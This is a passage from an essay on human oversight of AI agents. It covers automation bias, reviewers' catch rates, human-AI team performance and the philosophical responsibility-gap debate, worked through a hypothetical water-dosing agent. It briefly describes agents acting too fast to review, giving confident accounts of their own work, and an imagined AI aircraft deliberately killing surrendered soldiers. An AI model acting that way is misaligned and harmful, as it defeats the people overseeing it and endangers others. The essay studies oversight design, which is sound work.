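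Whether a study finds automation bias depends a lot on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online crowdworkers for tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their usual work found much weaker evidence of the bias or none. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check. Lack of incentive can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists were experts at a familiar task, although nobody's treatment depended on their answers in the experiment.

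The chief engineer can't take a value of c from any of these studies, but could measure one at the plant. Airports already test security staff this way, with software that projects images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. The utility could mix known-bad proposals into the operator's queue and block them from reaching the pumps. To find out how much of the failure is due to the AI, the engineer could use a measure that *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) takes from an earlier review. The operator records a judgment before seeing the machine's output, and the engineer counts how often a wrong output overturns a correct first judgment.

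The design of the approval screen also affects whether people correct the AI's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they viewed AI more favourably. A screen that takes one click to accept but requires a written reason to refuse would therefore be a poor safeguard. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. Explanations are less dependable because they can make people rely on the AI more. They help mainly when checking the AI's answer is much easier than working it out alone.

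### Whether people and AI do better together

A catch rate measures only part of how well human approval works. The larger body of research compares people working with AI against either working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. The combination did better where people already outperformed the AI, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that adding a person to an AI that was already superior frequently made the results worse.

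Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same three researchers have since built a self-updating meta-analysis in which AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the data. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (a unit based on how much individual results vary). But they still fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, compared with 0.23 in 2024.

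The 0.35 warrants caution. It rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone, and the results vary widely between experiments. The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the automated process. In many of the experiments, people produced an answer with an AI's help, which is a different task from accepting or refusing what it proposes.

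More fundamentally, overall performance can fall while safety improves. Suppose the dosing agent is right 99% of the time. With the error rates in the table, adding the operator would reduce the share of correct outcomes to about 97.5%, since the operator would block six good changes a day to stop one or two bad ones. An experiment that measured accuracy would show a clear decline, but the town would still be safer if a bad change did more than four times as much harm as blocking a good one. So the meta-analyses undermine the assumption that a reviewer improves decisions, but they don't show whether a reviewer prevents serious harm.

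People may also get better at reviewing. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the data from the 2024 paper and concluded that telling people how their decisions turned out, along with explanations from the AI, might improve joint performance. A waterworks operator would get only some of this feedback, because they can see how an accepted change affected the chlorine level but not what a refused change would have done.

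### Two comparisons without a reviewer

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several simulated doctors debate a diagnosis and decide which tests to order. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system found the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On cases from an emergency department, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

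None of these figures is for a doctor reviewing the system's work, but the gap is large enough to show that a generalist who overruled the system at every disagreement would lower the number of correct diagnoses. On the hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time and a typical doctor 36%, so the system must have been right where the doctor was wrong at least 47% of the time. The reverse can have happened at most 17% of the time, since the system was wrong only that often.

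But generalists may be the wrong comparison. Park (2026), in *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"), relays TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams normally handle cases this difficult. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to patients. Journals also publish cases because they are unusual, so a high score on them doesn't show how often the system would wrongly find something unusual in a patient with a cold.

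*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared the crash rates of human drivers and of Waymo cars operating without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even tiny bumps involving driverless cars, while people often didn't report their own crashes. The researchers therefore read the description of each Waymo incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. By that standard, Waymo had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, it was 3% higher.

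Waymo's own figures are more recent and more favourable. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers and 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. The company raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

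Neither comparison covers freeways. Teoh and colleagues add that about half of the Waymo cars in the crashes they counted were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, and that human averages include drunk and distracted drivers. There were no deaths, but the human rate would predict only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles. The president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which carried out the study, concluded only that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" (IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

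That is good evidence for letting these cars drive instead of people. It is much weaker evidence about whether to keep a person supervising them. Waymo publishes its mileage only for cars without a driver, so nobody outside the company can work out how often the same cars crash with someone ready to take the wheel. Remote staff can also advise Waymo's cars, so a person may be involved even in a "driverless" trip.

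### Laws that rely on a reviewer

Governments often require human oversight without asking for a catch rate. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking they require. He also argued that the promise of human checking makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. In the terms used above, legislators assume a high c and therefore allow systems with a high p.

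Green's doubts come partly from experiments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that Green and Chen gave people the case files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score, and asked them to decide. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. Green wants an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all, and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. He does not conclude that governments should remove the person and rely on the algorithm alone.

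The demand for evidence seems right, and engineers would demand the same of any other safety device. Green's pessimism about reviewers may not apply as well to the waterworks, where an operator can walk to the tank and test the water. Someone predicting whether a stranger will commit a crime has little information beyond the file that the algorithm has already processed, and may never learn the outcome.

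The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing high-risk systems be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness alone is a weak safeguard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists stronger conditions, such as training on cases where the machine is known to be wrong and a rule that overriding it must not damage the reviewer's career. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, add that overseers need enough power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation and the authority to act. An operator without these would catch few errors and might still take the blame, becoming what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

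One measurement isn't enough, either. Judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back towards their earlier habits. An operator who passes the test with planted errors might likewise behave quite differently months later.

### Releasing code that nobody has read

Programmers argued about the same question in 2026. In July, Robert C. Martin, whose book *Clean Code* taught many of them to write readable programs, said he no longer read any of the code his AI agents wrote. "That's the only way I can take advantage of their productivity," he explained. He relied on automated tests and quality measures instead, and said these gave him very high confidence in the code.

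Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, sees no inherent barrier to releasing software that no person has written or read, provided the whole process produces fewer defects than the human one did. He first asked how anyone could know that unread code was correct, but dismissed this as a knee-jerk response because code review, though one of the more effective ways of finding bugs, has always missed some. He does not claim that the industry has achieved this lower defect rate, and he notes that Martin has since retreated somewhat from the approach.

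Martin's list includes mutation testing, in which a program inserts faults into the code to see whether the tests detect them. This measures the share of inserted faults that the tests catch, and few teams have a similar measurement for their human reviewers. On this point, people who use mutation testing and don't read the code are doing better engineering than many who read it.

Seemann observes that a missing test leaves software underspecified, possibly without anyone realising it. Mutation testing can't reveal a requirement that is absent from both the code and the tests. If the same AI wrote both, it may have misunderstood the task in the same way twice. A person who knows what the software is for has a chance of noticing. The company that makes the dosing agent could reasonably leave the code that formats the weekly report unread, but it should have someone read the code that enforces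 the pump limits, because that code is short and rarely changes, and a mistake in it could make a town ill.

### When approval earns its cost

Most of the dosing changes can likewise go through without approval, because the agent or the operator can reverse them before the water leaves the storage tank. Monitoring the tank would catch many bad changes with much less work than reviewing all 300 in advance. Approval is more useful for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as switching to a new chemical supply or sending water to the town after a contamination alarm.

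Suppose a rule sends the operator three changes a day, leaving 20 minutes for each instead of four. Suppose also that one in twenty of these changes is harmful and that the extra time raises the catch rate to 0.8. If f is still 0.02, then excluding staff costs, review is worthwhile once H exceeds about half of K. The reviews take an hour a day, and each harmful change caught costs $375 in staff time. These numbers are also invented, but they show how much the benefit depends on choosing the right actions to review.

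A fixed rule outside the agent should determine which changes need the operator's approval, because an agent that fails to recognise a dangerous change will also fail to send it for approval. The rule should depend on the state of the water rather than the size of each change. Otherwise, small changes that are harmful only in combination would never reach the operator.

Reviewers also need information that the agent does not have. If a chlorine sensor reads too high, the agent will propose too little chlorine, and an operator who looks at the same reading will approve it. A longer review wouldn't catch the error, but a hand-held test of a water sample would, because it doesn't depend on the sensor. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of over 40,000 diagnoses that supports the general point. Groups that included both people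 and AI systems did better than groups of either alone, because the two made systematically different errors that tended to cancel out. That advantage depends on the people reaching their own diagnoses, because a reviewer who starts from the machine's answer is likely to repeat some of its errors.

### Whether this differs from older automation

Automation bias is not a new kind of moral problem. The same formula would apply if a supervisor had to countersign every change a junior technician made, and the supervisor would probably start signing without looking. Waterworks have also long used simpler controllers that adjust chlorine without human approval. An operator can check the dosing agent's proposals with a sample and a few minutes' thought, so ordinary engineering practice seems adequate for this agent as long as someone measures whether the checking works.

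Human approval is less adequate for systems whose work is harder to check. Jenkins and colleagues point out that a supervisor may see only an agent's final output when the mistake happened several steps earlier. They add that the agent may act too fast for anyone to review, or may give a confident account of what it did. Engineers have usually had a more senior person check difficult work. That fails when the AI is better at the task than any available reviewer, as MAI-DxO may be when the reviewer is a generalist working alone on a very hard case. The concern is then distinctive in degree, and adding more reviewers of the same kind would not remove it.

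## Testing whether anyone could be blamed: the responsibility-gap argument

Suppose the chief engineer lets the dosing agent act without human approval, and one night it adds too little chlorine and makes part of the town ill. The software company had tested the agent, the engineer had set sensible limits, and the operator did not see the change beforehand. According to a well-known argument in the philosophy of technology, there may be nobody to blame. If so, that is an objection to releasing such agents that has little to do with how often they fail.

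### Matthias's argument

The argument comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). In numbered steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. Some machines change the rules they act on while in use, so their makers and operators can neither predict nor control some of what they do.
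3. Therefore, the makers and operators are not responsible for those actions.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
5. Therefore, nobody is responsible.

The argument starts with the control condition, which Matthias uses to explain how manufacturers and operators divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The manufacturer passes control to the operator by providing a manual that describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible because everyone knows how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because no user expects that. But nobody can write an accurate manual for a machine that changes its own rules after it leaves the factory.

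Matthias says little in defence of the fourth step. He thinks society cannot do without learning machines, and asks for changes in moral practice and the law rather than for engineers to stop building them.

### A rover, a lift, a diagnosis and a robot pet

In Matthias's first example, a NASA technician steers a rover on Mars by radio. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the rover falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. He then imagines a rover that learns from its own video which terrain is easy to cross, and drives itself into a hole. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gained on Mars. But the loss of the first rover was nobody's fault either, so learning has not removed any responsibility that existed before. An accident that is nobody's fault is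 a responsibility gap only if it seems that someone ought to be responsible.

The next example is a lift system in an office tower that learns traffic patterns to shorten waiting times. It leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. Matthias argues that the manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this, even with a mathematical proof that the system would eventually reach the shortest overall wait. But the manufacturer could have added a fixed rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited three minutes, whatever the system has learned. Engineers can often rule out an outcome without predicting the behaviour that would have led to it.

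Matthias also discusses a program that looks for lung-cancer cells in biopsy images. Its developers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this meant more false alarms, which can cause healthy patients distress and expense. He thinks the programmer is not responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. He seems right that the programmer is not to blame, but the developers foresaw these errors and preferred them to missed cancers. A patient could reasonably ask them to explain that choice.

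An obvious remedy is to have a pathologist confirm every diagnosis, but Matthias replies in a footnote that the program is meant for places without one. If every machine could have its own expert, he adds, "nobody would need the machine in the first place". This is a good objection to requiring approval of each action, but it is too sweeping, because people also use machines to spread scarce expertise further. If the program flagged 40 patients out of 1,000, a pathologist in a distant city could check those 40 images and catch many of the false alarms.

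In the last example, an imagined version of Sony's robot dog, AIBO, discovers that galloping saves its battery and injures a small child by running into them. Matthias asks whether the manufacturer, the parents or nobody is responsible. Even if nobody could have foreseen the galloping, anyone could foresee that a robot experimenting with its gait in a family home might hit a child, and the manufacturer could have capped its speed. Blame seems more fitting here than in the other examples, and the manufacturer can be blamed.

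### From coder to creator of "software organisms"

The examples draw on a history of programming. Matthias thinks the programmer has gradually turned from a coder into a creator of "software organisms". The table summarises the stages he describes.

| Method | What the programmer still controls | What the programmer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Line-by-line programming | Every statement | Nothing |
| Expert systems, which reason from stored facts and rules | The facts and rules, which people can read and correct | The order in which the program uses them |
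| Neural networks | The network's structure, inputs and outputs | Readable knowledge, so that people can only infer it from tests |
| Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error | The method of learning | A finished system to test, because errors in use are part of learning |
| Genetic programming, which breeds programs by simulated evolution | The conditions of selection | Authorship of the program itself |
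| Autonomous agents | What the agent is for | The chance to watch it and step in |

As the programmer's influence on the machine's behaviour shrinks, the influence of its surroundings grows. This historical account is broadly convincing about who controls the machine's behaviour, but the programmer or their employer still decides whether to release the product, what it can act on and who may use it.

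Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, give a version of the argument for safety engineers. They distinguish causal control, which is control over what a system can do, from epistemic control, which requires understanding how it decides. If each copy of a system keeps learning from its own surroundings, regulators can no longer approve a whole type of car or aircraft after examining one example, and investigators may struggle to tell a design error from a learning error. Porter and colleagues add that delegating a task, even to another person, always opens some gap, and that autonomy widens it substantially. This claim about degree is easier to accept than Matthias's conclusion. Porter and colleagues also note that ignorance does not excuse someone who took too little care to find out.

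### Sparrow's version for weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The aircraft is working properly and has understood its orders. It has a reason for the attack, such as avoiding the burden of guarding prisoners, but not one that could justify the killing. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime.

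Sparrow considers three candidates for blame: the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine. He thinks the programmers are not responsible if they disclosed that the weapon might attack the wrong target, or if it has since learned so much that its choices no longer reflect their work, much as parents are not responsible for children who have left home. The commanding officer is a better candidate, since officers already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts that comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but not for weapons that really choose their own targets. He thinks nobody can punish the machine unless it can suffer in a way that would move us to sympathy. These arguments defend the fourth step, which Matthias left undefended.

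Sparrow holds that a war is just only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it, because enemies are owed at least that much respect. He regards occasional accidents for which nobody is responsible as regrettable but inevitable failures to meet this condition. But he thinks it is wrong to use a weapon at all if its nature means that typically nobody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. An army could declare an officer responsible, but that would risk punishing the officer for something they did not control. He thinks having a person approve each attack would avoid the problem only for a while, because faster fighting creates pressure to remove that person. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on an AI's judgment about which aircraft are hostile.

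Sparrow's argument depends largely on the assumption that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else is responsible for what it does. This is false of human beings, since a hired killer acts autonomously and the client is still guilty of murder. Parents are not usually responsible for what their adult children do, but they do not send them out to fight, as an officer does with an autonomous weapon.

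Sparrow's own comparison with child soldiers also counts against his argument. He says that when child armies kill civilians, nobody is responsible for the deaths. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, uses a similar case to argue that the officer who armed the child is responsible. In 2012, the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children and using them in fighting, rather than of each killing the children committed. An officer who deploys an unsuitable weapon could be held responsible for deploying it in the same way.

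Other critics attack Sparrow's idea of a machine autonomous enough to relieve people of responsibility but not to bear any itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* calls the idea incoherent and denies that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. The Gradient's essay questions whether punishing robots is impossible. Whether robots can be punished hardly matters for a waterworks, since punishing the dosing agent would satisfy few residents.

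### Responsibility without control

Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, think Matthias has "overstretched" the control condition. People can be responsible for damage done by their children, their pets or workers in their factories, often because whoever profits from an activity should also bear its costs. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, explains that Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008), in *Learning robots interacting with humans*, rejected the control condition on similar grounds. Johnson's own example is strict liability, under which a company must pay for a harm even if it was not at fault.

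These cases show that somebody can owe compensation without having had control, but not that anybody is to blame. Marino and Tamburrini allow that a gap in moral responsibility might remain. Their reply still weakens Matthias's argument, because he mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together and says that traditional concepts cannot bridge the gap.

The Cambridge chapter also challenges the control condition for blame. Suppose a driver with epilepsy has a seizure and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control of the wheel, but chose to drive knowing that a seizure was possible. The chapter concludes that the driver is responsible, and so is someone who sends out a self-driving car knowing that such cars sometimes hit people. But most people would not blame a driver who had been free of seizures for years and had a doctor's permission to drive. Control over the earlier decision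 is therefore enough for blame only if that decision took an unreasonable risk.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich rejects a different step. He accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility needs control, but denies that commanders lack it, because someone who decides whether to send a weapon out has control over whether it harms anyone. The chief engineer has this kind of control and can also shut the agent off. This control is much less precise than control over each dose, but Matthias never shows that responsibility needs more precision.

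Engineers' professional codes may give them an additional reason to accept responsibility. Nagenborg, Capurro and colleagues (2008), in *Ethical Regulations on Robotics in Europe*, note that the codes of the main professional bodies for electrical engineering and computing commit members to making decisions that protect the public. Developers who disclaimed responsibility for complex robots would break with how their profession defines itself. Nagenborg and colleagues admit that it can be hard to determine who is responsible for what, but see no reason to stop trying.

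A promise to be responsible for a system does not give anyone control over it, and a profession could promise too much. But an engineer who cannot control a system well enough to keep the promise can refuse to approve it. If they approve it anyway, they can hardly use their lack of control as an excuse, since it was a reason to refuse.

### Answering for a known failure rate

The makers of a learning machine may know how often it fails even if they cannot predict a particular action. Matthias dismisses this point in a footnote. He writes that even if 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors, "and therefore not a useful answer to the responsibility question".

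Engineers seldom have such guarantees for any machine. The international standard IEC 61508 sorts safety equipment by how often it fails to act when needed. Equipment at its second level may fail up to once in every 100 emergencies. Designers of large passenger aircraft aim to keep each kind of catastrophic failure below about one in a billion flight hours. They do not know which flight will have such a failure, but nobody would excuse them from answering for the design because of that.

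Suppose tests show that one in 100,000 of the dosing agent's changes is harmful. At 300 changes a day, the agent makes 109,500 in a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one harmful change that year is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^109,500 ≈ 67%

The chief engineer would not know when a harmful change would happen, but would know that one was more likely than not. If ten utilities ran the same agent, the software company should expect about 11 harmful changes a year in total. It would be strange for the company to call any of them unforeseeable.

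Knowing how often an agent makes harmful changes does not settle whether anyone is to blame for one. If the operator used to make five a year, replacing the operator with an agent that makes about one is probably reasonable, and the engineer may not be at fault when that one occurs. But the engineer would still owe residents an explanation of why the rate was acceptable, and the utility might owe them compensation. Matthias is therefore right that some failures are nobody's fault, but people who know the failure rate know enough to answer for the decision to accept it.

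A learning system's error rate can be hard to know. Marino and Tamburrini examine a mathematical theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, which can sometimes guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a learned rule will be wrong in no more than a share ε of cases. Both δ and ε are small numbers chosen in advance. The guarantee holds only if later cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. It also limits how often the system errs but not how badly, so the rare errors could all be disasters. In practice, developers mostly rely on tests with examples held back from training, and good results can mislead them if those examples are unlike real use.

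Testing for rare failures also takes a long time. As a rule of thumb, if none of n independent test changes is harmful, the testers can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful changes is below 3/n. To show with that confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, the dosing agent would have to make 300,000 changes without a harmful one, which would take 1,000 days at the plant. If the agent kept learning throughout, the result would be an average over many slightly different versions of it, and might not apply to the latest.

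If the makers of such a machine do not know its failure rate, as Matthias could fairly say, the case against them is stronger. They can be blamed for the release itself if they had no good estimate of how likely the machine was to poison people.

### Gaps as human choices

Johnson argues that a technology cannot determine who is responsible for it. Engineers, funders, regulators and the public all influence what gets built, and they may prefer machines that people can understand. If they accept an uncontrollable machine, they must still decide whether to accept that nobody is responsible for it. Johnson concludes that a responsibility gap could occur, but only through human choices, not technical complexity alone. She worries that calling a gap inevitable could make people comfortable with one.

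This is persuasive about accountability, the kind of responsibility Johnson mainly means, in which someone owes an explanation to others who can judge it. A town can require its chief engineer to explain every harmful dose, but that doesn't make the engineer deserve blame. Sparrow's worry about punishing officers unfairly concerns what they deserve. Johnson's reply is therefore much better at showing that someone can always be required to explain a harm than that someone is always at fault.

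*Responsibility gaps and technology: Old wine in new bottles?* (2025) connects this disagreement to an older one. In 1962, the philosopher Peter Strawson drew attention to resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes we take toward each other's conduct. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether these attitudes respond to independent facts about who is responsible, or whether being responsible depends on our practice of holding people responsible. If there are independent facts, it can turn out that no one is responsible, so a gap is possible. If responsibility depends on our practice, people who face an unfamiliar machine may only need to extend that practice. On this view, the problem lies in how we think about responsibility, not in the technology. That seems correct about the philosophical puzzle, which doesn't depend on AI, but engineers still have to decide what to do while philosophers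 disagree.

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls Matthias a fatalist and contrasts him with deflationists, who think existing institutions can absorb the uncertainty. It places Daniel Tigard, who develops a corrective, forward-looking kind of responsibility, between them. Tigard thinks our practices of holding others responsible are flexible enough to cope with technology, so he denies that it creates a gap at all. After an outbreak of illness, correction would mean finding what went wrong and making sure the company and the utility change it. This might be most of what the residents want, but it would not tell them whether anyone had wronged them.

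Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, goes further and calls the gap a "mirage". She argues that a language model trained to maximise a reward cannot be governed by norms, because it treats every boundary as something to trade off. She concludes that the model bears no responsibility and that all of it falls on people: designers for the system's architecture, deployers for where and how they use it, and operators for checking its output.

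Sarma's inference does not work, because it assumes that people must be responsible if the machine is not. Nobody may be responsible, as when lightning burns down a house. Matthias himself says that the machine bears no responsibility, in the fourth step of his argument, and concludes from this that nobody does. Sarma's list is still useful, because it names the decisions that each group controlled. The operator is its weakest entry, since operators may have no realistic chance of catching the agent's errors. Sarma partly allows for this by blaming deployers who leave people too little time to check.

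### Gaps in control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, give the clearest argument that responsibility gaps do not exist. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed. They argue that in supposed examples, either the harm was an accident, so blame was never fitting, or someone is indirectly to blame. People who could have stayed sober, for instance, are indirectly to blame for what they do when too drunk to control themselves.

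Matthias's examples fit this distinction fairly well. The rover's loss was an accident, while the robot pet's manufacturer could have acted earlier to prevent the injury. The definition does make the conclusion easier to reach, since it implies that anyone who feels blame is fitting but finds nobody to blame is mistaken. Sparrow's surrendering soldiers are the hardest case for this view, because a deliberate killing does not feel like an accident. But if the machine is not a moral agent, the killing is more like an animal attack than a murder, and it is natural to ask who deployed the machine.

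Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is a control gap, which is a mismatch between the causal control an agent has and the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. The dosing agent has causal control over a town's chlorine but may not grasp why the town's health matters more than cheaper chemicals. People have a duty to close such gaps, for example with safety engineering or human control. This concept is more useful to the chief engineer than that of a responsibility gap, because a control gap exists before anyone is harmed and the engineer can do something about it.

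*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in finding out who is to blame, and a control misalignment is a wrong distribution of control. The Cambridge chapter illustrates the first with chewing gum on a pavement. Someone is responsible for dropping it, but you will never find out who. A plant could have a control misalignment if the operator can stop the agent without understanding it, and the company that does understand it has no way to stop it. Others have sorted responsibility gaps into four kinds. *Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) argues that the supposed AI gap reduces to the problem of many hands and to questions about group agency. None of these revisions requires anything unique to AI.

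### Agents that stop learning at release

Many of today's AI agents do not fit the second step of Matthias's argument. Their developers train a model and fix its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, before releasing it, and using the agent does not change them. Matthias believed that practically useful machines would have to learn during operation, and the wide use of these agents is evidence against this. Fixing the weights also restores some control. Engineers can test the same version that will run at the plant, and if they record all its inputs, they can later replay a bad decision to look for its cause.

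But fixed weights do not make behaviour predictable. The dosing agent may meet a combination of readings that nobody tested, or act on a false weather report from an outside service. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to agents whose behaviour depends on several sets of instructions, tools, sensors and other agents, and says that no party has complete control. That is true, but complete control is too high a standard. Nobody has complete control of an employee or of a car on an icy road. Matthias requires only sufficient control, and a utility that can limit the pumps and cut off the weather service may well have it.

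Memory brings back part of the original problem. Suppose the agent notes in March that a chlorine sensor reads too high, and keeps discounting the readings after a technician replaces the sensor in April. It would then behave differently from a copy at another plant, even though the two have identical weights. However, the note is ordinary text that an engineer can read and delete. Matthias worried least about the old expert systems because people could inspect and correct their stored facts in the same way. It is still hard to know how the model will interpret the note.

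Recent writers disagree about who is responsible for such agents. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats an agent as a proxy for its designer's intent, but gives the end user final responsibility for choosing to use the service. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) instead describes a "proxy gap", in which users know less about what an agent does on their behalf and have less control over it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that responsibility is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs, and asks whether it should lie with the owner, the user who triggered the behaviour or the organisation that deployed the agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) asks what happens if an agent has no identifiable owner. These are serious practical problems, but they are different from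 having no plausible candidate for responsibility, since they involve either several candidates or one whom nobody can find.

### Harm that nobody could foresee

The Cambridge chapter concedes that there may be a gap if nobody could have foreseen the consequences. People need to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact route to it. The dosing agent might underdose the water for a reason that surprises everyone, but unsafe water is the first thing a water engineer would worry about. Unforeseeable kinds of harm are more likely with an agent that can also send email, spend money and write programs. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) adds that some AI systems have nobody in a role like a military commander's, which already includes answering for what others do. The chief engineer can reduce both problems by removing tools the agent does not need and naming someone to answer for what it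 does.

Some unforeseeable harm would remain, and in this respect the agent differs from a junior technician. A technician who carelessly poisoned the water in a way no supervisor could have anticipated would be to blame, but the agent cannot be. It is more like a well-tested valve that fails for a reason no one knew at the time. Most people would call that failure an accident, and the same judgment applies to the agent, so the gap is not a new kind of moral problem. But each time a utility replaces a technician with an agent, some harms that would have been the technician's fault become accidents for which no one is to blame.

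Having no one to blame may not be a great loss. The Cambridge chapter argues that blame serves mainly to prevent further wrongs and to affirm the victim's worth, and that both are possible without it. Programmers can repair the system, and a funeral can honour someone who has died. The point about repair is convincing, but a funeral does not tell a family why the death happened, and Sparrow is right that the bereaved should have an explanation. Investigators have usually started by questioning the person who acted, and they cannot rely on an AI agent's account of itself in the same way. To that extent the concern is stronger in degree for AI agents, and the people who released the agent have to explain which harms they looked for, what they found and why they accepted the remaining risk.

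## Assigning responsibility when no one person can be blamed

Suppose the dosing agent makes part of the town ill, and a thorough inquiry finds that nobody was at fault. The residents then have no one to blame, but they may still want an explanation, money for their medical bills and some assurance that it will not happen again. The lack of a culprit does not automatically deprive them of any of these.

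### What the residents would be missing

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) splits the responsibility gap into four gaps. The table applies them to the waterworks.

| Gap | What is missing | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone who worked on the agent has a legitimate excuse for the bad dose |
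| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to each other | The operator cannot tell a worried neighbour why the chlorine fell |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their actions to the public | The utility tells a public hearing that only the software company knows |
| Active responsibility | People who see their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | The company thinks safety is the utility's job, and the utility thinks it is the company's |

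Matthias's argument concerns only culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci deny that learning machines created even a culpability gap, because large organisations already had one. A self-driving car may depend on its driver, a carmaker, two software companies, data from other drivers and several government agencies. Anyone involved might contribute to an avoidable crash and still have a good excuse, since they could not have predicted how all the parts would interact.

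Active responsibility fits less well on the list of responsibility gaps. Developers who ignore their duty to prevent harm still have that duty, and engineers would ordinarily call ignoring it negligence rather than a gap. But a chief engineer can do more about this item than about the others, because the failure starts before anyone is hurt.

Some residents may also want somebody punished. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that this wish will often go unmet. In brief:

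1. When an agent causes harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment for it.
2. Robots will cause more and more harm.
3. Neither the robots nor the people who made them will deserve punishment for it.
4. Therefore, people will look for a culprit and find none.

For the first step, Danaher cites experiments in which people punished those who broke a group's rules, even when doing so left them worse off, and matched the punishment to how blameworthy the offender was. The offenders in these experiments were human, and people may react differently to a faulty machine. The third step depends on Danaher's view that ordinary carelessness is not enough to deserve punishment.

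He thinks lost compensation is fairly easy to replace, for example with an insurance fund, but a fund cannot provide someone who deserves punishment. The danger is that an angry town will punish someone who doesn't deserve it, and the operator on shift is the obvious target. Still, he does not conclude that people should stop building robots.

### Whether a missing culprit matters

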